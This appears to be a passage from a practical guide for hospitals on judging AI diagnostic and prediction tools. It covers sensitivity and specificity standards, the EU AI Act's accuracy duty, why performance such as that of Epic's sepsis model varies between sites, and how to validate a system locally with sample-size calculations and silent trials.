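There are decent reasons to set a higher standard for software than for doctors. A system's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that AI decisions may be harder to contest and may be biased. Requiring a system to outperform humans by some margin also gives some protection if it does worse in the clinic than in the seller's study.

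The cost of a high standard is easy to overlook. Suppose 1,000 people call about chest pain and 100 of them have an emergency.

| | Emergencies referred (of 100) | Needless referrals (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84 | 594 |
| Swedish physicians' minimum | 95 | 450 |
| Swedish public's minimum | 100 | 450 |
| An invented system that meets neither minimum | 92 | 495 |

The system in the last row would catch eight more emergencies than the nurse and send 99 fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. But it would fail both groups' standards, so callers would keep getting the nurse's results.

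The case for a lower standard is strongest where patients wait too long for care or get none. For example, a clinic might have 1,000 patients with worrying moles, 20 of whom have skin cancer. Its dermatologists find 95% of the cancers in the patients they examine, but they can see only 400 people in time. If they see patients at random, they find about 8 cancers. If a system with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks everyone first, it flags 115 people, 17 of whom have cancer. The dermatologists can see all 115 in time and find 16 of the cancers, about twice as many as without the system, even though the system is less sensitive than they are.

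That gain depends on having dermatologists to see the patients the system flags. In a region without any, lowering the standard for the software won't help. The example also exaggerates the benefit, because family doctors already try to refer the most worrying cases first. And the three people the system wrongly clears may feel reassured and put off seeking care again.

Requiring better-than-human performance seems reasonable when a system would replace good care that patients can actually get. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly argue that a system that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologists, but that a lower level may be enough for one that supports family doctors. If the hospital accepts a lower standard because of a waiting list, it should write that reason into the profile and revisit the standard when the list gets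 shorter, because a temporary measure could otherwise become an excuse not to hire.

### The dispute over fixed minimums

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity", whose simplicity would appeal to many buyers, has no basis in decision analysis, though they grant that it sounds reasonable when the aim is to find at least 90% of cancers. The threshold needed to reach 90% sensitivity depends on the model's specificity and on prevalence, so the rule may require a very different trade-off from the one doctors would choose.

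ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, illustrates the problem. In the study of 2,403 women, its sensitivity was 93% at a threshold of 20% and 88% at 31%. A hospital that required at least 90% sensitivity and then tried to avoid false alarms would choose a threshold between those two. Without deliberately choosing the ratio, it would treat a missed cancer as about as bad as two to four needless operations, whereas the usual threshold of 10% implies nine.

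The rule can also lead a clinic to choose the wrong product. In the invented clinic with 58 appointments, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 9 cases, while one with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity finds 14. A minimum sensitivity of 90% would exclude the second system, even though it finds more cases.

Even the meaning of a minimum can be unclear. Chu and colleagues report the same 78 answers as a minimum specificity of 95% in their text and as fewer than five false alarms per cancer found in a table. These requirements differ because the relationship between them depends on how common the cancer is. If the tool finds 90% of cancers, five false alarms per cancer found corresponds to a specificity of about 91% when 2% of patients have cancer and about 99% when 0.2% do.

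There are still good reasons to set a numerical minimum. A hospital needs grounds for rejecting a bid, a developer needs a target, and a regulator can't run a separate simulation for every hospital. Writing the minimum down in advance also stops a committee from lowering its standards after an impressive demonstration.

A simulated profile partly satisfies both sides. It gives a buyer figures to put in a tender, but the figures are pairs of sensitivity and specificity, based on what happens to patients. For the invented clinic with 58 appointments, the minimum sensitivity would be about 90% at a specificity of 93%, 64% at 95%, and 60% at 97%. Systems that only just meet these figures do no better than the doctors, so the clinic should ask for higher performance.

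The tender should also allow for sampling error. If a study of 1,000 healthy patients measures a specificity of 93.5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 95%. If the true specificity were 92%, no sensitivity would be high enough to meet the clinic's minimum. The clinic could require the whole interval to meet the minimum, or ask for a larger study.

The profile resolves only part of the objection. Its figures apply to one clinic, so they don't give the national minimum a regulator might want. Someone also has to decide how much each outcome matters, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is ethically controversial. Stanford's profile avoids that comparison by counting only deaths, so a false alarm matters in it only when it takes another patient's appointment.

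### The "appropriate level of accuracy" in EU law

The EU's AI Act has the same problem on a larger scale. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. "Accuracy" here means how well the system does the task its makers designed it for, and the Act sets no minimum figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that the Act leaves open. A clinic can settle most of them for itself in its target product profile.

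| Choice | What someone has to decide | What a target product profile contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting measures | Which aspects of performance count | An outcome that matters to patients, such as cases found or deaths |
| Balancing measures | How far a gain in one makes up for a loss in another | A trade-off that follows from appointments and outcomes |
| Measuring them | Which patients to test on, and how to express uncertainty | Very little, since this takes data from suitable patients |
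| Setting the acceptance threshold | How good is good enough | The line beyond which patients do better than under present care |

The Act places this duty mainly on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They must document and justify the measures they used, and give the expected performance overall and for particular groups of people. Hospitals, as "deployers", must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. Providers judge what is appropriate against the system's intended purpose, but they cannot know how many appointments each hospital has. A system could therefore comply with the Act and still overwhelm a particular clinic.

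Technical standards are unlikely to set the minimum performance for a particular clinic. European standards bodies were still drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness in January 2026, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedures and documents but leave the hard choices to AI providers. Companies that follow an adopted standard are presumed to comply with the law.

An amendment has also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, the duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives late standards and late national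 arrangements for assessing products as reasons for changing the law.

Until then, device makers must still meet the EU's existing medical device rules, and it is unsettled how those rules will fit with the AI Act. MedTech Europe, an industry association that had recommended the delay, notes in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that medical technologies remain subject to both. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the main framework (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on reforming the device rules (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), so the accuracy duty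 for medical devices could change again before it takes effect.

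## Why performance changes from one hospital to another

A hospital that has written down its minimum sensitivity and specificity will compare them with the seller's published figures, which almost always come from other sites. The same software can sort patients well in one hospital and hardly better than chance in another. This has several causes, and a committee that knows them can often guess whether a figure will be higher or lower at its own hospital.

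### Milder disease and more complicated patients

A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity, so people often describe them as independent of the setting. This is why the invented system could keep its 90% in clinics with 20% and 2% prevalence. That result assumes the sick patients are equally easy to recognise in both clinics and the others equally easy to clear.

Suppose a system flags 98% of patients with advanced disease but only 66% of those with early disease. Among patients without the disease, it clears 95% of those who are otherwise well but only 70% of those with a similar-looking illness. Its sensitivity and specificity at each hospital are then averages of these rates, weighted by that hospital's mix of patients.

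| | Seller's study | First-contact clinic | Specialist hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition whose disease is advanced | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| Patients without the condition who are otherwise well | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 74% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94% | 80% |

Prevalence and case mix usually change together, because family doctors refer the patients who look most ill. If the clinic with 2% prevalence is a first-contact clinic like the one in the table, the system misses about 5 of the 20 sick patients in every 1,000, instead of 2, and raises about 61 false alarms instead of 98.

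A real system, Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, shows the same pattern. It estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of the index at the same cut-off. Among adults aged 65 or over, its sensitivity was 23% and its specificity 98%. Among patients with metastatic cancer, its sensitivity was 63% and its specificity 70%. The cancer patients probably had higher scores overall, including those who survived the year, so more of those who died and more of those who survived scored above the cut-off.

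AUROC can change too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the current version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. They grouped emergency patients by how urgent their cases seemed on arrival.

| Urgency on arrival | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
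|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| Urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 |
| Emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| Immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 |

The top row is based on only 30 septic patients, but the trend is clear. The AUROC falls because people who need immediate care for a heart attack or a major injury also have a fast pulse and low blood pressure, so they are hard to tell from people with sepsis. Having more septic patients doesn't in itself lower the AUROC.

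### A different definition of the condition

Two hospitals can also get different figures from the same patients and flags if they define the condition differently. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Under a strict definition, 50 patients have the condition and the system flags 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Under a looser definition, 80 patients have the condition and the system flags 48 of them, so its sensitivity falls to 60% and its positive predictive value rises to 48%.

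Sepsis is especially prone to this because no single test proves that a patient has it. Dutta and colleagues tested the model on the same visits using three established definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, the definition researchers mostly use and the one the model was trained on, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The definition used for American hospital quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. The one designed for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

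The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times. The typical septic patient met the surveillance definition 1.7 hours after arrival and the quality-reporting definition 5.8 hours after arrival. An earlier onset leaves less time to collect data for the model, which may explain part of the gap in AUROC. A seller could correctly report an AUROC of 0.94 for the same model that a hospital correctly measures at 0.85.

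### Equipment and record-keeping

A model can use only the patient data that staff enter and machines record. For example, nurses at two hospitals might each take a feverish patient's temperature at noon. At the first, the thermometer sends the reading straight to the record. At the second, a nurse types it in at two o'clock, so an alert that depends on the fever will come two hours later.

Blank fields cause problems that are harder to notice, because a blank can mean different things at different hospitals. When Mass General Brigham set up Epic's model, it assumed that patients with no entry for oxygen supply were breathing ordinary air. This is sensible where nurses fill in the field only for patients on oxygen. In a hospital that records oxygen on a separate form, the same rule would make some of the sickest patients look healthier than they are.

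Software that reads medical images can learn to rely on differences between cameras or scanners. If most of the cancers in the training photographs came from a specialist clinic with one brand of camera, and most of the harmless moles from a screening clinic with another, the software may partly learn to tell cancers from moles by the camera used. This does not help at a hospital that photographs everyone with the same camera.

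The speed of a hospital's laboratory can also matter. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its current sepsis model's scores in the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, because those early scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They had to exclude patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at the University of Michigan.

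The researchers excluded some septic patients, then set the cut-off at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the rest. In practice the excluded patients would be misses, and counting them that way lowers sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A faster laboratory would narrow that gap without any change to the model.

### Signs that clinicians have already acted

Hospital records reflect what clinicians think as well as their patients' condition. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a lactate test for 80% of septic patients before anyone records the diagnosis, and for 5% of other patients. A program that flags everyone with a lactate order would have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity there. It would be useless at a hospital that measures lactate in every patient on arrival, because it would flag them all. It wouldn't help the first hospital either, since the doctors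 who ordered the test already suspected something.

No real model is that crude, but the clue is strong. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, they came close to the published performance of models that use the full record.

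Developers routinely check for data leakage, where a model is trained or tested on information that would not have existed at the time of the prediction. Yang and colleagues point out that this check can't catch the problem, because the lactate order was in the record when the model made its prediction. The order also needs to be there when the hospital wants help.

The outcome label can also depend on clinicians' decisions. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody suspected or treated is therefore labeled as not having sepsis, and a model that also missed that patient is scored as correct.

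### Changes over time

The hospital where a developer tested a model also changes as doctors adopt new tests and treatments and new diseases appear. The effect on the model's performance is hard to predict. Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of intensive care or death, had an AUROC of 0.80 at the University of Michigan both for patients with Covid-19 and for those without. In another study, which Patel and colleagues include, it was 0.63 among 500 Covid patients.

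Using a model can also change patient care, which changes how accurate the model appears. Suppose a system flags 400 patients a month and 100 of them develop organ failure, so a quarter of the flags are correct. If staff start treating flagged patients early and prevent 20 of these cases, only a fifth of the flags will look correct, although the system has become more useful. Alerts can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so false alarms may be counted as correct. They think the effect was small in their study because the share of patients with sepsis didn't change and all four health systems had already used Epic's earlier alerts.

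Many studies can't detect change over time because of how they divide their data. If researchers assign patients to the training and test sets at random, the model learns from patients who came after some of those it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026) examines this problem with household surveys from Bangladesh. The researchers kept the models and their inputs the same but divided the data in different ways. As the title indicates, this changed how useful the models seemed, judged partly by how many children health workers would have to contact to find one who would otherwise die before the age of five.

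### What happened to Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, nearly one in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients, or 67%.

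The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, mainly blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but hospitals buy an early warning tool to find patients whose sepsis clinicians haven't yet recognised.

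*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. The point about the cut-off is weak. A higher one would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more septic patients than the 67% it did miss, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on a cut-off.

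Epic's better argument is that the model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the people an alert is meant to help. There was one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations flagged. If a nurse spends five minutes at the bedside for each flag, finding one takes about three hours, which some hospitals would consider worthwhile.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), a research letter, examined whether Michigan was unusual, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, several illnesses at once, or cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill, and that such models may be most useful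 in hospitals with less severe cases.

In the hospital-level figures that Patel and colleagues obtained, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the hospital with the least sepsis, 4%. But among the seven hospitals with rates between about 4% and 8%, sepsis rate and AUROC are only weakly linked. One hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60. A hospital therefore can't work out its own AUROC from its sepsis rate.

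Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that each hospital can retrain on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model first.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
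| Septic patients whose sepsis began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model flags 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Wong and colleagues ran the old and new versions of the model on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. But the hospital mattered about as much as the version. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at its best site it did slightly better than the new model did at its worst.

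Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients bring with them than sepsis that starts in hospital, which tends to be more complicated. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist centres, while Emory and MetroHealth included community or safety-net hospitals. The mix of visits probably contributed too. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon. Many of the short-stay patients must have gone home, and such patients are easy to tell from septic ones.

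The row of scores shows the risk of copying settings from another hospital. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its septic patients, perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14.

A month after this study, Patel and colleagues published their analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for the readmission model (Epic's figure was 0.73), 0.76 for the End-of-Life Care Index (Epic's was 0.89) and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index (Epic's was 0.80). The pooled sepsis figure is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any particular hospital, because chance explains almost none of the variation between the eleven sepsis results, and nine of them came from the nine-hospital letter and the other two from Michigan.

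In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. Epic also said that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each site and that the company already advises customers to test locally. This is fair about the technology, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, when 95 used the new one. Retraining also left large differences between the four systems. Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 encounters, which a small hospital might need years to collect.

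Singh had also asked whether the model recognises sepsis before clinicians do. Yang and colleagues compare the two versions. In one study of the early model, the AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers removed predictions made after the first sign of treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The drop below 0.5 may partly be an artefact. If septic patients are scored only until their treatment starts, while other patients are scored throughout their stay, the other patients have more chances to get a high score.

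The current version's AUROC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. They kept the original cutoff time for patients who had no such order before meeting the criteria, so the stricter test did not change the results for those patients.

Dutta and colleagues found that the model's measured performance depends on which clinical order ends the evaluation. Stopping at the first culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Yang and colleagues caution against treating such a drop as the share of performance that came from clinicians, because stopping early also changes which patients are left and how many of them have sepsis. Even so, the new model seems to detect some sepsis before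 the staff act, which was doubtful for the old one.

### Sepsis Watch in another health system

Performance doesn't always fall when a model moves to a new hospital. Duke University developed the Sepsis Watch model on data from patients who came to its hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model without retraining at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The test used 205,005 emergency visits from 2020 and 2021, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 in all four emergency departments, two of which have no hospital attached.

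Some of this success may come from the task. The researchers looked only at the first 36 hours of emergency visits, where sepsis is easier to recognise than on a ward or in intensive care. They used Duke's earlier definition of sepsis, so performance didn't drop because of a change of definition. Many of the measurements in that definition, such as pulse and white blood cell count, are also the kinds of data the model receives. Most of the researchers also worked at Duke. None of this makes the result wrong, but the result can't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because nobody ran the two on the same patients.

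Although the AUROC was steady across sites, the model performed very differently in use. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the study's preprint by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, reports results with the cut-off set at each site so that one flag in five was correct. The model then found 76% of septic patients at the largest emergency department but only 27% at one of the stand-alone ones, even though that site had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.960. Sepsis was probably rarer there, so only a very high cut-off could keep the flags that reliable. If that department accepted one correct flag in six, the model would find 60% of its septic patients.

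### A maternal risk model in Nigeria

Models developed in richer or better-documented places may perform less well elsewhere. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a system that sorts pregnant women by risk from their age, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and blood glucose. Its AUROC was 0.964 on the Asian datasets used to train it and 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

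An AUROC of 0.865 is better than several of the sepsis results above, but the other measures are more worrying. With specificity held at 80%, sensitivity fell from 96% to 75%, so the model would miss about 21 more of every 100 high-risk women. The average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. The model still ranked the women by risk mostly correctly, but a clinic that used the predicted risks to decide whom to send to a distant hospital would be relying on badly wrong numbers.

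The choice of training data had a large effect on performance. Models trained on one public collection kept an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while the AUROC of those trained on another fell to 0.816. Simple recalibration and a plain logistic regression transferred better than the complex ensemble.

Public datasets of this kind can also make a model look better than it is when it is tested on data from the same source. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* reports 562 repeated readings in a set of 1,014 records. If copies of one record end up in both the training and the test data, the model can score well on that record by memorizing the answer. The Nigerian test excluded 1,987 duplicates, which should have reduced this problem.

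### Groups hidden in the overall figure

Performance also differs between groups of patients within one hospital, and an overall figure can hide this. Suppose the invented system flags 180 of a clinic's 200 sick patients, which matches its advertised sensitivity of 90%. Of the 200, 180 belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority. The system finds 168 of the majority patients and 12 of the minority patients, so its sensitivity is 93% for the majority and 60% for the minority. If it also found the eight minority patients it misses, sensitivity for the minority would rise to 100%, but the overall figure would rise only to 94%.

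In Nigeria, the system performed worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC for them was 0.581, and it wrongly flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. The low AUROC is partly explained by the model's reliance on only a few inputs, including glucose, which is less useful for ranking women who all have high readings. The group was also small, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.73. The false alarms would still be a burden, because they would send many women for care they don't need.

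An overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC in the group that matters most. At Mass General Brigham, it was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 4,328 of the 5,832 septic patients. The 0.75 is the relevant figure for a doctor on a ward. The overall figure also counts pairs of patients from different groups, so it isn't an average of the group figures. Almost any model can rank a septic patient on a ward above someone who went home with a sprained wrist, and there were many such easy pairs because 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department.

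Results by race were more reassuring. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.88 for White patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.92 for Black patients. Wong and colleagues found that differences between groups mostly followed how common sepsis was in each, with no major exceptions to this pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Sepsis Watch performed similarly for Black and White patients in Ohio.

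These audits have two weaknesses. Groups with the same AUROC can still have different sensitivities at the hospital's cut-off if one group's scores tend to be lower. And if clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audit counts the untreated patients as healthy and can miss the unfairness it was meant to find.

Results for small groups need particular care. Only one of the 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics at Mass General Brigham had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, and the AUROC was 0.80, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.81. There was also one case by the surveillance definition, but the AUROC was 0.04. One case is too few to show how well the model would protect other pregnant women with sepsis, however narrow the interval.

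## Testing the system on local patients before and after adoption

A committee can use other hospitals' results to identify possible problems, but it has to test a system on its own patients to find out how well it sorts them. This testing, called local validation, begins with the published evidence and a written plan. It continues after adoption because patients, equipment and software keep changing.

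### Reading the evidence and writing the plan

Published studies can save a hospital the trouble of testing a plainly unsuitable product. The committee should look for a study whose patients, equipment and software version resemble the hospital's, and check who ran it. It will often find little evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 38% of the studies were independent of the maker.

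The hospital should then write the test plan before anyone sees a result. The plan includes the condition and the method of diagnosing it, the threshold, the time window, the software version and the lowest acceptable performance, taken from the target product profile.

The plan also has to specify what counts as one result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* scores the current version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways. When each hospital stay was counted once, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When every prediction was counted separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and about 4% of the alerts were correct. The 14.5% figure applies to a team that reviews each flagged patient once, while the 4% figure applies to a nurse who has to answer every alert.

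If the hospital chooses its threshold from local data, it needs to test that threshold on different patients, because a threshold nearly always looks better on the patients used to choose it.

### How many patients the test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of patients who have the condition. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a margin d on either side, the formula is

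patients with the condition = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / d²

With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the test needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139 patients with the condition after rounding up. Dividing this number by the prevalence gives the total number of patients needed.

| Margin | Patients with the condition | Total at 20% prevalence | Total at 2% prevalence |
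|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 175 | 1,750 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 695 | 6,950 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 1,925 | 19,250 |

A clinic that sees 50 eligible patients a week would need 14 weeks to reach 695 and more than two and a half years to reach 6,950. Rarer conditions need even more patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports sepsis in 0.34% of visits to two children's emergency departments, where the same precision would take about 41,000 visits. These totals are averages, so the hospital should continue until it has 139 cases rather than stop automatically at patient 695.

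Specificity is rarely the bottleneck. The 695 patients include 556 without the condition, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 2.5 points.

Sensitivity is much harder to estimate for subgroups. If a tenth of the 139 sick patients belong to a minority, the hospital has only about 14 of them to test on. A system that flags 12 of those 14 has a sensitivity of 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 96%. The hospital should publish that interval and say that it doesn't yet know whether the system is sensitive enough for that group.

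Checking predicted risks takes more patients than checking a flag. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated a Covid-19 model whose predictions were exactly right and tested it on 100 different samples of 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% depending on the sample. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it before drawing a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point and offer free software that calculates the number needed for a given model and setting.

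*P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, uses their method to calculate how many patients would be needed to test a future model. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected cases to within about 10% either way would require 1,538 patients at 20% prevalence and 18,839 at 2%.

### What a small hospital can do

A small test can still expose a bad system. If a seller promises 90% sensitivity and the system finds only 21 of the first 35 sick patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 74%, and the hospital can stop the test there. If it finds 32 of the 35, the interval runs from 78% to 97%, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the system meets a minimum sensitivity of 85%.

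Five small hospitals with 28 cases each could pool them to reach 140. They would need to use the same software version, threshold and definition of the condition. They should also look at each site separately, because the average can be high even when one site does badly. If sensitivity is 97.5% at four hospitals and 60% at the fifth, the average is still 90%.

A hospital can also use test results from a similar hospital, although similarity is hard to judge from a description. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes measuring it patient by patient. The researchers developed a model at four of five hospitals, tested it at the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. They then separated the test patients who resembled the development patients from those who didn't. At some hospitals, unfamiliar patients seemed to account for much of the drop in performance.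 At Hospital 5, a larger gap remained, which suggests that the model itself was less reliable than it had appeared. A small hospital could use the same approach to see which of its patients another hospital's results apply to, but it would need a statistician.

The most practical option for a rare condition is usually an enriched sample. The hospital takes its last 139 patients with the condition from its records and a random 200 without it. Suppose the invented system flags 125 of the first group and 20 of the second. Sensitivity and specificity are both about 90%. Of the 145 flagged patients, 125 (86%) have the condition, but that share doesn't apply to ordinary use because the hospital chose how many patients with and without the condition to include. Using the hospital's real prevalence of 2% in the formula for positive predictive value gives 16%. This correction works only if the 139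 are a fair sample of patients with the condition. If the records contain mainly the obvious cases, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

### Running the system silently

Hospitals can't tell from old records whether a system will work in live use, when the network may be slow or a blood test missing. To find out, they use a silent trial, also called shadow mode. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define it as connecting the system to the hospital's live operations without letting it affect patient care. The system receives each patient's data as they arrive, and the hospital stores its output where the treating staff can't see it.

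The hospital should include every eligible patient in order of arrival, even those with blurred images or incomplete records. The results should also include cases the system can't process, since staff will have to handle them some other way. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what a silent trial tests that a study of old records doesn't: whether the inputs arrive reliably, how much data is missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical.

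Running a silent trial requires supporting software. *STEP* (2026) describes software for silent trials in pathology that finds eligible cases, fetches their data and tracks failures and retries. The AI system must not change during the trial, because an update halfway through would leave the hospital with two tests, each half the size. A trial also needs approval. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board in the United States usually reviews it by a faster route but must decide whether the software is a medical device.

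The hidden output may point to a cancer that the staff have missed. One sensible safeguard is for a clinician outside the treating team to review serious disagreements once the routine decision is final, and to contact the team if a patient is in danger. The hospital should still count the case as the system and the staff first judged it.

A hospital that already relies on an alert can't get a clean test by running the system silently. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently, but their four health systems depended on the alerts. A new system can still run silently behind the old one, as long as evaluators remember that the old alerts are influencing treatment.

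### Finding the patients the system missed

The most tempting shortcut, checking only the flagged patients, hides the cases the system misses. In the clinic with 20% prevalence, the invented system flags 260 of 1,000 patients, 180 of them correctly, and misses 20 patients with the condition among the other 740. If nobody investigates the 740, the hospital finds none of those 20 and the sensitivity appears to be 100%.

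*Beyond overall accuracy*, an article on software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, recommends either establishing the diagnosis in everyone or checking a random sample of the unflagged patients and adjusting for the sampling. Suppose the clinic checks a random half of the 740 unflagged patients and finds 10 cases. It has to double that number, since the other half probably contains about as many, so the sensitivity is 180 / 200, or 90%. If it forgets to double the number, it gets 95%. The estimate is less certain than one from a full check, because it depends on only 10 cases.

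The clinicians who make the diagnosis shouldn't know what the system predicted. Where a full investigation would be risky or expensive, they can follow the unflagged patients long enough for missed disease to appear.

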